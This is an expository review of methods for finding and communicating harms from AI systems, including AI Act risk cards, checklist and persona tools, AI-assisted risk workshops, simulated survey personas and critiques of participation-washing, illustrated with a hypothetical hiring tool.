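The top of the card gives the system's name and purpose, who runs it, who it affects, and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists benefits, then risks with their mitigations, then the data and models. Grids of filled boxes show which groups each benefit or risk concerns. The bottom lists contacts for reporting a problem, the company's registered office and any certificates. A QR code leads to the full report.

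Twelve people in three focus groups helped design the card: five AI developers, three compliance experts and four "ordinary individuals". They listed what they needed and sketched their own cards, from which the researchers derived eight requirements. The researchers then revised the card among themselves over four versions. They limited phrases to about ten words and avoided technical terms. By a standard readability formula, the first version still suited readers aged 16 or 17, which is demanding for a text meant for everyone.

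The test involved 235 people in the United States: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one system and a full report about the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each system's report had the same content as its card, but at greater length.

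After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask for the system's removal, and gave their reasons. Two of the paper's authors scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

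| Result | Developers | Compliance experts | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of the report (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of the card (out of 100) | 67 | 69 | 63 |
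| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The card raised quality by at least a full point in every group, and the difference was highly significant overall. The time savings, between 17% and 25%, are less certain because individual times varied widely. Members of the public saved about a minute on average with the card, but the standard deviation of their times with it was over five minutes.

The card appears to have helped members of the public a good deal and developers even more, so these results don't show that it levelled expertise. Developers' emails scored 0.26 points higher than those from members of the public with the report, and 0.61 points higher with the card. The comparison is rough because the groups wrote to different readers and the raters knew which group each email came from.

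The scoring may also have favoured the card. Emails earned points for covering risks and mitigations, and the card prints each risk next to its mitigations, so participants could do well by putting its contents into sentences. Finding the relevant facts quickly is useful to a person complaining to a company, but the study did not test the separate skill of noticing a risk that the card's author has left out.

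### When the same word hides a disagreement

Legal texts also need translating into plain language. *RAI Guidelines*, published in 2024 by Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, presents a method for producing guidelines that are grounded in regulations but usable in both technical and non-technical roles. For example, the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before introducing a high-risk system. For the hiring tool, this could become a request for the engineer to list the inputs that affect a rank and for the product manager to explain them to the recruiters before launch, which both could follow without asking a lawyer to interpret the law.

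Guidelines, labels and cards can serve as boundary objects, which people in different professions can use together while understanding them differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed the idea in a 1989 study of amateurs and professionals at a zoology museum in Berkeley. For example, the company's lawyer may see the label "reinforces existing biases" as a warning of discrimination claims, while the engineer may see it as a reason to check the training data. They can review past hires together without first agreeing on what bias is.

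The difference matters when they decide whether the problem is solved. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for technical posts, and the company considers 400 of the men and 60 of the women qualified. The tool shortlists half of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so 200 men and 30 women reach the recruiter.

The engineer calls this fair because a qualified woman has the same chance as a qualified man. The lawyer notices that the tool shortlisted 25% of the men who applied and only 15% of the women, and asks whether the company could justify that difference in court. Both could have signed a document that promised "a fair ranking". An applicant might take "fair" to mean that a person reads each application. The applicant might also ask who decided that only 60 women were qualified, which neither percentage shows.

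In *Designing Responsible AI*, Horzyk, Rowe and colleagues describe a workshop that reveals such differences. They ran it with 33 doctoral students from several disciplines, split into nine groups. Each group received five cards with terms related to responsible AI and had five minutes to rank them by importance. Students could add their own terms on blank cards. The groups then turned the cards over, read definitions from research papers and policy documents, and reconsidered their rankings.

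Later, the students planned an AI product with a budget of £10,000 and a year to build it. After 20 minutes, the facilitator cut these to £2,000 and three months. The groups then had to choose which of their responsible measures to keep, so they had to apply a shared word such as "responsible" to a decision about money.

Ten students from the third round rated the workshop out of 5.

| Question | Average rating |
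|---|---|
| Was the workshop engaging? | 4.9 |
| Was the language accessible? | 4.4 |
| Did the scenario help to put abstract principles into practice? | 4.1 |
| Did it improve understanding of core concepts? | 3.8 |
| Did it help to identify steps for one's own research? | 3.4 |

The students enjoyed the workshop more than they could use it, which is common in training. Five named the scenario as the most useful part, and two named the work on definitions. There were only ten ratings, all from doctoral students in language technology and related fields, so the results may not hold for a lawyer and an engineer working toward a launch date. Still, the card exercise takes only about ten minutes, and the hiring company could easily try it with "fair", "qualified" and "reliable".

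### Who controls the translation?

Every plain description leaves something out, and usually an expert decides what. Some participants in the card study noticed this: one developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a member of the public complained that a filled box was no use without an explanation. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which non-experts found a short description of a model easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less with the short one, which may be reasonable.

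Simple wording can hide uncertainty. The card gives an accuracy figure for each model. Its designers say that a team could add error rates or confidence intervals, but readers won't know to ask for them. The risk level at the top could also mislead people. It is a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for, so "limited risk" doesn't mean that a particular product has been found unlikely to harm anyone.

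Experts' control over the vocabulary is harder to see. About a quarter of the lay people surveyed for *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* worried about unemployment, but only ten of the ethics statements it collected from published research papers mentioned it. The researchers were writing about their own papers, so they were not answering quite the same question, but a glossary drawn from their statements could easily omit job losses. The original Data Hazards labels came from reading papers on data ethics, and none of the 11 current labels mentions job losses either. A recruiter who fears that the ranking tool will replace her would have to file that concern under "may cause direct harm" or the general label.

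Plain language can express uncertainty, though it may take an extra sentence. Suppose the company tested the tool on 40 suitable applicants who had taken years out to care for a relative, and the tool missed 12 of them. "It misses 3 in 10" sounds too certain, so the company could add, "We tested only 40 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to nearly 5 in 10." The extra sentence needs no statistical terms, and an applicant could use it to demand a larger test.

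The card can link to details it leaves out. A focus group participant from outside the field suggested this, and the QR code does it. But the study compared the card with the report and did not test them together, so it can't show how many people would follow the link or understand what they found. A company should therefore put any fact that could lead someone to object, such as the penalty for short jobs, on the card itself and leave model versions and test procedures for the report.

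Participants can also supply the words. Thurlby and Di Cara propose asking groups which worst cases the labels don't cover and what a new label for them would look like. The blank cards in Horzyk and colleagues' workshop let participants do the same. This only works if the participants' wording is kept during editing. In the card project, participants sketched the first designs, but the researchers made the final choices without giving them a vote. The researchers had good reasons for some of these choices, such as removing icons that would have cluttered a small card.

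In the hiring workshop, an agency worker might write "they'll think I can't hold down a job". An engineer will want to shorten this to "tenure bias" so that colleagues know which input to check. But the shorter phrase leaves out the insult, which is part of the reason for rating the harm as severe. The facilitator can record both phrases and ask the agency worker whether the two mean the same thing.

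## Do these aids help people find more harms?

A form or a set of cards is useful if it helps people notice harms they would otherwise have missed. No complete list of a system's harms exists to check against, so researchers count the problems people write down and ask someone to judge them. Three recent experiments did this with people who build AI products or took on that role. In all three, people with the new aid wrote down more problems, but it is less clear how much of the increase came from the aid itself.

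### AI LEGO

In the interviews that shaped AI LEGO, Wu and colleagues found that developers usually write the first draft of a plan because they know what is feasible, but the product managers and designers who receive it often can't follow it. AI LEGO therefore gives the plan a fixed structure, with a block for the developer to fill in for each stage of the work, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. Each block has a prompt. For the dataset, for example, the developer is prompted to explain where the data come from and how they will be prepared.

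A reviewer then opens each block and answers a checklist question about it, such as whether the chosen model and proxies suit the task. The reviewer can also describe personas, or have GPT-4 generate three, and ask GPT-4 what each would fear from the plan.

In the experiment, the developer in each of the six teams wrote three plans, one for each of the set-ups below. The 12 product managers and designers then reviewed their own teams' plans.

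- **Google Docs:** a free-form plan, with a table from Microsoft's Harm Modeling framework for recording risks.
- **Checklist:** a plan in blocks, with a question for each stage.
- **Checklist and personas:** the same, with simulated stakeholders added.

The planned systems came from real incidents and included a résumé-screening tool, a gunshot detector and a program for allocating vaccines. The order of the set-ups varied between teams. Each review took about 15 minutes and ended when the reviewer ran out of ideas. Two of the paper's authors then rated every problem for severity and likelihood, without knowing which set-up had produced it.

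| Set-up | Problems found per reviewer (mean) | Likelihood (median, 1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | 1.9 | 2 |
| Checklist | 3.7 | 3 |
| Checklist and personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

All three differences in the number of problems were statistically significant. Problems found with either version of AI LEGO were also more likely to occur than those found with Google Docs, but adding the personas made no significant difference to likelihood. Severity did not differ significantly between the set-ups. With only 12 reviewers, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

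With the checklist, reviewers got a new layout and new questions, but they also got a different plan, because the developer had answered prompts that the Google Docs version lacked. Five of the 12 reviewers complained of unclear jargon in the Google Docs plans, and none complained of it with AI LEGO. Perhaps a clearer plan would have helped them just as much without any checklist. Giving every reviewer the same plan would have separated the effect of the plan from that of the checklist.

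Wu and colleagues also counted as problems some fair criticisms of a design that don't name anyone who would be worse off. Their scoring guide includes examples such as an objection to the choice of performance measure and a complaint that users could give feedback only with a thumbs up or down. The checklist asks about performance measures directly, so its users were bound to write more remarks of this kind. One remark on each of three blocks would have exceeded the Google Docs average.

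The comparison between the two versions of AI LEGO is cleaner, because the plans had the same format. With personas, reviewers found almost two more problems each. Eight of the 12 credited their better results mostly to the personas, and one designer said the personas had brought to mind effects on labour markets and people's finances. But using the personas was an extra task, and the paper doesn't report how long reviewers spent with each version, so some of the extra problems may have come from extra time.

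The two reviewers in each team read the same plans in the same order, yet the analysis treats all 12 reviewers as independent. Only three teams had the résumé-screening tool, one in each set-up, so one developer's unusually clear plan could have affected the results. The raters also disagreed a good deal at first and settled their differences by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

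Although the paper is about teamwork, the reviewers, including a product manager, a designer and a developer, worked alone. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that experienced individuals find more to criticise in a plan when a tool guides them through it. A group that included a recruiter and two applicants might benefit more or less than they did.

### Brainstorming with an AI assistant

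Govers and colleagues studied groups, and developed their AI assistant in five workshops with 28 people. In two workshops, participants worked without AI and described the help they would have liked. In the other three, they tried an early version, based on GPT-4.1, which posted its own ideas every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could hint at a neglected topic in three to five words, suggest a complete risk, sort the group's notes into clusters or look up similar incidents.

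Ten more workshops, with 54 people, tested this version. Six teams discussed a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. Two used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two wrote ideas freely on a blank canvas. In each pair, one team had the assistant and the other did not. The other four teams used only the two structured methods, and discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. The table shows how many entries the teams produced.

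| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI produced 48% more entries than teams without it for the chatbot, and 22% more for the kidney system. But their counts for the kidney system add up to 138 entries with AI and 98 without, which is 41% more. The 22% figure fits only the benefits, where teams with AI had 33 entries and the others had 27.

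The correction makes the assistant look more useful, but adjusting for group size makes it look less so. The kidney teams with AI had three more members. They produced only 11% more entries per person (9.9 against 8.9) and listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). The chatbot teams with AI still listed more risks per person, 6.4 against 5.7. Per-person figures are somewhat unfair to larger teams, since a group of seven rarely has seven-fifths as many ideas as a group of five, but raw totals are unfair to smaller teams.

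The extra entries were also mostly not risks. The chatbot teams with AI listed more than twice as many benefits as those without it, and the kidney teams with AI listed twice as many mitigations. Govers and colleagues put the share of the AI teams' entries that came straight from the model at under a quarter. Across both products, the teams with AI listed 119 more entries than the others, and just under a quarter of their entries would be about 95. The model's own writing could therefore account for most of the lead, in which case the people using AI had hardly any more ideas of their own than the people without it.

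Five annotators rated each entry. They rated the chatbot risks from teams with AI somewhat higher for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), severity (3.56 against 3.30 out of 5) and probability (4.83 against 4.40 out of 7), but not significantly higher for originality. For the kidney system, the risks from teams with AI differed significantly only in being more specific to the product. The mitigations from teams with AI also scored slightly higher for effectiveness.

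Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, since anyone can imagine a lonely person talking to a chatbot but few people know how doctors allocate kidneys. However, the annotators worked in law or AI engineering and didn't have to know about transplants, so they may have been unable to recognise good examples of kidney-allocation risks.

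Participants mostly turned to the assistant when they were stuck or short of time, and one admitted that under pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". They used its note-sorting function most readily. The researchers also noticed that the risks participants identified themselves were more about society and the long term, while the risks the model suggested were mainly about what an AI system might get wrong.

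#### Ten teams or hundreds of ideas?

Only one team worked with each combination of product, method and AI help. The statistical models account for the method and the presence of AI but not for the team, so they treat the 176 chatbot risks as independent, although the risks came from six conversations. Ideas from one team are related because people build on each other's suggestions. In one workshop, for example, someone who worked in policy proposed an approval process for chatbots like the one for medicines. If that person had joined a different team, the idea and whatever followed from it would have counted toward that team's score.

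There are 20 ways to choose which three of six teams get the assistant, so even if it made no difference, the three teams that had it would come out as the best three about one time in 20. With four kidney teams, the two with AI would come out on top one time in six. Yet the paper reports several differences for the chatbot that chance would produce less than one time in 1,000. It could reach that figure only by counting ideas instead of teams. The results justify a larger trial, but they are weak evidence that the assistant improves a harm analysis.

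The same caution applies to the comparison of methods. After the chatbot workshops, Govers and colleagues dropped free-form brainstorming because they saw a clear advantage in structured methods. Their ratings of the chatbot risks support that advantage for only one of the two structured methods.

| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Probability (1–7) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 |
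| Futures Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 3.40 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 3.44 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.46 |
| Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 |

Empathy Mapping did best on all three scores. The Futures Wheel did no better than a blank canvas on plausibility or probability, and its scores fell from ring to ring. This is expected because a distant consequence occurs only if everything before it does. Rewarding plausibility therefore lowers the wheel's scores when it finds indirect harms, which is its purpose. The averages also cover 256 risks, but the six evaluation teams listed only 176, so the averages seem to include the five development workshops.

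For the kidney system, the wheel's first ring produced more severe risks than Empathy Mapping (3.95 against 3.30). There were too few teams to tell whether the product or the participants made the difference. A company choosing between the methods would do better to consider which one suits its participants.

Chatbot teams that had the assistant also reported less anxiety than those without it (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more confidence in assessing risks. They were more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97). The kidney teams showed no such differences.

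Surprisingly, the teams with more risks on the canvas liked the product better. They had also listed many more benefits and mitigations, which may have reassured them. But nobody had carried out any of the mitigations, so the chatbot was no safer. If an assistant had the same effect at the hiring company, the product manager might leave the workshop more confident in the ranking tool even though it hadn't changed.

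### Stories for developers who see no problem

A checklist or an assistant helps only people who are willing to look for harms. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation where many developers were unwilling to do so. The organisation had templates, training and staff who coached the teams. Even so, when asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. Another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

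The researchers call such developers "non-champions". They suspected that news reports about race and gender had led these developers to believe that harm happens only in other people's products, so they showed each developer short, invented stories about harm from the developer's own system.

A program built on GPT-4o writes these "sticky stories". It lists the people a system might affect, including some whom developers easily overlook, and combines them with different types of harm. It then rewrites the results to make them more surprising and concrete, and picks the two most severe. In one story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down while the one disabled employee who needs it is inside.

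In the experiment, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects. The recruitment advertisements mentioned only the evaluation of machine learning, to attract people without a special interest in ethics. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, which covered a different fairness goal, some received two sticky stories and the others received two ordinary ones that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. The reported averages imply groups of 16 and 13.

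| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The paper's introduction reports a tenfold increase in time spent, but these figures show that people with sticky stories spent twice as long as people with ordinary ones, which is still a large effect. The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change within each group. But both groups did the tasks in the same order, so the comparison between them is sound. It suggests that developers think longer about striking examples than bland ones.

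One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying they didn't really believe in Responsible AI and recorded no harms in the first task. The participant called a sticky story very implausible, but then conceded that such a tool could work worse on code by people who don't write in English. The five participants who already promoted Responsible AI behaved much the same with either kind of story. This supports the idea that the stories mainly provide motivation, which committed people already have.

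Participants spent some of the extra time reading rather than thinking about harms. They could also ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five of them. Everyone had to think aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more diligent than they would be at their own desks. A participant who wrote down a harm that resembled one in a story counted as having found it, so the numbers include harms that participants recognised from the stories as well as harms they thought of themselves.

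Nobody rated how likely or severe the harms participants found were, which matters because the program selects stories for their drama. GPT-4o rated 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. A team that has just read about a disaster may spend its time on shocking but unlikely harms and neglect the mundane ones that affect people every week. At the hiring company, a sticky story might be most useful for getting a reluctant engineer to attend the workshop.

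Two months later, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little or no change. These replies are encouraging but anecdotal, because people who have changed something are more likely to reply and nobody checked what they said.

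### How to score a list of harms

The three experiments measured success in different ways, and the choice of measure can decide which aid looks best. Suppose one group at the hiring company lists five ways the tool could underrate women. Another group lists two harms, that agency workers lose interviews and that rejected applicants can't get an error corrected. The first group scores higher if researchers count entries (five to two), but the second scores higher if they count kinds of harm (two to one). Neither count shows that the engineers already knew the tool could underrate women but had never thought about agency workers.

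*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over three rounds, shows some better ways to collect ratings. The survey covered 24 areas of risk, and experts rated only the ones they knew about, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. They worked from detailed written descriptions of each severity level, which makes it more likely that two people mean the same thing by a 4. They also divided their probability across several severity levels. Choosing a single level would hide, for example, a 5% chance of catastrophe from a system that will probably cause minor harm.

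Workshops can easily apply the rule that people should rate only what they know. Applicants know how a missed interview affects them, and the engineer can test how often the tool misreads a file, so it makes sense to give most weight to the applicants on severity and to the engineer's tests on likelihood. But the survey defined expertise as knowledge, professional experience or research on AI harms, so losing a job to a faulty ranking would not have been enough to qualify someone as an expert.

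Combining the ratings can also remove harms that few people noticed. Tantalaki and colleagues kept a harm only if at least half of the annotators chose it for a given story, or kept the top-ranked harms if none reached half. That rule suits their aim of finding the strongest links between types of bias and types of harm, but in a workshop of seven people it would delete a harm that only the agency worker had recognised. The facilitator should keep such entries and check whether the facts support them.

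Tang and colleagues add a separate score for urgency, meaning how soon a team should deal with a risk. This score can change which risks the team handles first. For example, the penalty for short jobs may be no worse than other harms on the list, but it becomes much harder to undo once the tool has rejected a thousand people.

### Can a simulated applicant replace a real one?

Reviewers found more problems when they used AI LEGO's personas. Using personas also avoids participants' fees, travel and scheduling, so a company might decide not to invite any participants. Wu and colleagues reject that use of their tool. They call the personas a starting point and doubt that a language model will reveal blind spots that come from lived experience.

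In an example from their appendix, GPT-4 invented Samantha, a human resources manager who uses a résumé-screening tool and has about 200 résumés to read for every post. Her simulated concerns included bias against employment gaps and unusual careers. These are real problems, and raising them would help a product manager who had never considered them. But Samantha is a user of the tool, so a team that stopped with her would not have heard from any applicant, real or simulated.

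The instructions also ask every persona for concerns about the plan, so the model will supply some even if a real person would have none. One designer in Wu and colleagues' study worried about this, because only further research could show which harms were real and which mattered most.

Research on simulated people in other fields has had mixed results. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites studies from fields including politics, economics and market research in which language models matched human answers well, and others in which they failed systematically. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how studies define a match, since a model can get a group's average opinion right and still be wrong about most of its members.

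Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a stricter test. They built personas of real members of a Dutch survey panel from data collected before 2023. Three language models then had to predict how the same people had answered later questions. For each of two prediction tasks, the researchers sampled 500 people. These are GPT-5.4's results on the task about core topics such as health, work and values:

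| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Answers that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% |
| Background, such as age, household and income | 51% |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52% |
| The same, with the most relevant earlier answers added | 53% |

The best result from any model was 54%. Years of answers from a real person thus improved predictions by only a few percentage points over knowing nothing. A workshop persona is usually one invented paragraph, which is closest to the second row.

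The personas did better at reproducing how answers were spread across the whole panel, and their accuracy differed little by sex, age or type of household. They did worst on questions about lived experience and on people whose answers were unusual. Those are the answers a harm analysis needs, because the common ones are usually easy to guess. The choice of model mattered less than the kind of question, so a newer model may not solve the problem. But the study used multiple-choice surveys and didn't measure whether a persona can suggest a harm that a team would find useful. AI LEGO's results suggest that it can.

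Simulated participants may also misrepresent a group and make its members seem more alike than they are. Wang and Morgenstern (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found this when they compared four models, all now old, with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. If the hiring company simulated three mothers returning to work, all three might object to the penalty for career gaps, while three real mothers might disagree about whether they want a recruiter to see the gap at all.

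Real people also reveal things by the way they answer. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes Rehearsim, a tool that 21 participants used to practise research interviews on simulated people. The participants often found the answers plausible but unsurprising. The simulated people were unusually articulate and cooperative, whereas real interviewees may be brief or cautious and need several follow-up questions. For example, an applicant who has been in prison might hesitate when asked about a two-year gap, while a simulated applicant would probably give a clear explanation. The team could learn from the real applicant's hesitation that many people will leave the field blank, and that the tool must not treat a blank as a bad sign.

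A persona also can't correct the group. In the invented workshop, an applicant's remark about other employers persuaded the engineer to raise a severity rating. If a language model had written that remark, the engineer could have dismissed it as a guess, and nobody in the room could have backed it up from experience.

Personas are still useful before real people take part. AI LEGO's reviewers found them most helpful when working alone or on an unfamiliar subject. The product manager could run a few personas the day before the workshop and turn the concerns this produces into questions for the applicants. If a harm comes only from a persona, the facilitator can mark it as unconfirmed until someone in the position the persona represents has reviewed it.

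## Does taking part give people a say in the decision?

Even a real applicant may have no power over the outcome of a workshop. In the invented session, the two applicants contributed what they knew. Both wanted a recruiter to read every application before the company rejected anyone, but the decision was up to the head of recruitment, who had not attended.

### Work, consultation and justice

Critics object most strongly when a company describes such an arrangement as sharing power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

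People participate through work when they produce or correct the data that a system needs. They label photographs for a small fee, solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or carry a phone whose movements help predict traffic. Many don't know they are contributing, and most receive nothing for it. By this definition, everyone who applied to the hiring company in the past ten years has participated in building the ranking tool, because their applications train the model.

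In consultation, a company asks people for their views during a short project and then moves on. Sloane and colleagues draw a warning from urban planning, where some cities require a participation workshop before they approve a development. Experts can satisfy that rule by holding the workshop, even if they ignore what residents say.

Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, with frequent contact and enough openness for participants to learn what the designers know. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling machine learning can achieve this.

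The first two forms can be mistaken for the third because people use the same words for all of them. A company that trained a model on a community's data can say that the community helped to build it. The hiring company could advertise a tool "designed with jobseekers" after a one-afternoon workshop with two applicants. Neither statement is false, but both suggest a partnership that never existed. This is the core of participation-washing, and it can happen without bad intentions. The workshop's organiser may want to share power, while the marketing team knows only that a workshop took place.

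The problem gets worse as a company grows. Sloane and colleagues point out that software companies expect to sell to new customers without a matching rise in costs, but each new consultation costs money. If the hiring company licenses its tool to a hospital group whose applicants include nurses trained abroad, the claim about jobseekers will probably stay on the brochure, even though the original workshop included no such nurses.

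The paper recommends different remedies for different forms of participation. People whose activity trains a system should be able to consent, refuse and be paid. Each consultation should be designed for its setting. Anyone who uses the language of justice should commit to a lasting relationship. The paper is a short conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often participation-washing occurs, but it does give companies the honest option of labelling a consultation as one.

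### Being included is not the same as taking part

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation from inclusion. A person can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting in it. Applicants who sat through a workshop in silence would still be included in it, so attendance alone doesn't show that people participated.

People can also exercise power by refusing to take part. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then had to stop companies from obtaining the recordings. They argued that sharing the data would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future, and they set rules requiring any technology built from the data to primarily benefit Māori people.

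Birhane and colleagues contrast this with a volunteer network of more than 400 people that produces translation data for African languages. The volunteers run their project democratically, with public agendas that members vote on, but they have little control over what others do with their work. Because they share their results openly, a company with more computing power could build a profitable product from them and owe the speakers nothing. Birhane and colleagues call this co-optation and present it as a risk, but don't report that it has happened to this project.

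The Māori speakers had influence because they could withhold something developers wanted. The hiring company's applicants are in a much weaker position, because the company already has their data and an applicant who refuses to take part in the workshop loses only the fee.

Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and the seventh co-wrote it during an internship at DeepMind, so this criticism also comes from inside the industry.

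### How much influence participants have had

To find out how common such limits are, Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They searched computing conferences and a large digital library for the papers. Two of the researchers coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. The projects came from universities, companies, public bodies and non-profit organisations.

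| What happened in the project | Papers (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Participants had input on the model, such as its inputs, goals or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
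| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |
| Participants helped to plan their own role in the process | 0 |

In most of these projects, participants could influence how the system looked but not what it did. With the hiring tool, for example, they would choose how the screen shows an applicant's rank without discussing whether having held short jobs should lower it.

The count of zero for rejecting AI may reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, so a project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably not have been included. Their interviews with 12 researchers whose papers were in the collection are better evidence. The researchers reported that discussions with stakeholders often covered how an organisation would use AI but not whether it should.

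Participants had a say in purpose and scope in one in ten of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed, far below the 65% in Mushkani's atlas where participants helped formulate the problem. Much of this gap probably comes from the atlas's stricter entry rules, since Delgado and colleagues accepted papers based on their methods. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what to expect when researchers call a project participatory.

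Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, reached a similar conclusion by placing recent approaches on Arnstein's ladder. Most approaches informed or consulted people, and few made them partners or delegated control to them. The two reviews appeared at the same conference and probably drew on some of the same papers, so they are not fully independent. Corbett and colleagues also found that papers are often written in a style that makes it hard to tell how much power participants had, which helps to explain participation-washing. A customer who reads "co-designed" on a website has even less information than someone who reads the whole paper.

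### Inside commercial labs

Published papers reveal little about companies that don't publish, so for *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that the labs' approach to participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

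Many interviewees named methods they had heard of but could not describe using them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually subject experts, about a product's design or usability. It was unclear who was responsible for involving the public, and staff got little recognition for the work. Companies also saw reasons to keep quiet about it, since details might help competitors or attract bad publicity.

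One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The interviewee also said the company could use a conversation with a few Black people as proof that it was being fair. These are the study's most serious examples of participation-washing, and they resemble the pressure that an interviewee described to Kallina and colleagues. Both examples come from one person, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

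Groves and colleagues recruited interviewees through 47 personal invitations and posts in two online groups. Many of those who agreed were already interested in the subject, so their difficulty in naming examples is stronger evidence that examples are rare. But a large company may run projects that one employee has never heard of. The interviews also ended nearly four years ago, two months after ChatGPT's release, and labs' practices may have changed a lot since then.

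Groves and colleagues sorted the methods that interviewees mentioned by how much power each usually gives participants. They put co-design and workshops under tokenism, and participatory design and citizens' juries under citizen power. This may surprise companies that treat co-design as the ambitious option. But how much say people get also depends on whether the company has committed to following the result. A citizens' jury whose verdict the company may ignore gives people less say than a workshop whose decisions it has promised to follow.

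### General-purpose models and the participatory ceiling

Suppose the hiring company, instead of training its own model, rents a general-purpose language model from another company and instructs it to rank applications. The recruiters' screen might look the same, but the applicants would now need to influence both companies, and the model's provider doesn't know who they are.

Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape them. Their first reason is that people contribute most when they can draw on a situation they know. A general-purpose model isn't built for any particular situation, so its developers must ask abstract questions. A teacher may have useful views about a tutoring program in her own classroom but much less to say about whether respect should matter more than clarity in a model's responses.

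The few organisations that can afford to build such models also have little reason to give outsiders any control over decisions. They may not be liable for harm that a customer's product causes, and a formal partnership with a campaign group could expose them to criticism or regulation.

Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written set of principles gave participants only a limited say. About 1,000 adults in the United States voted on principles for a model's behaviour and could propose their own. The developers kept those with broad agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it gave the public the least influence where people disagreed most. Participants also had no say over what the company would use the model for.

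The second part of the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the first, because the limit it describes is not inherent in the technology. A new law could change a company's incentives. Suresh and colleagues reply that even a public institution would have to coordinate developing one model for everybody, and would be just as far from any particular clinic or office. The problem of too many and too varied people would remain.

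They therefore propose moving most participation to two layers above the general model, which they call the foundation. The "subfloor" sits directly above the foundation and is a set of shared data, tests and rules for a whole field, such as healthcare. Non-profit organisations, unions or local governments would own it. The "surface" sits above the subfloor and is one tool in one place, where local people can decide whether they want it at all.

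Three hypothetical cases, each discussed with an expert in the field, show what the middle layer could do. For software that turns a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes, patient groups could list the errors that would harm their members and pool recordings of different accents, since a single clinic would not have enough. In journalism, a union could license its members' articles together and demand payment from model developers. In banking, when a system wrongly blocks people's card payments, they could report it to working groups that look for patterns of discrimination.

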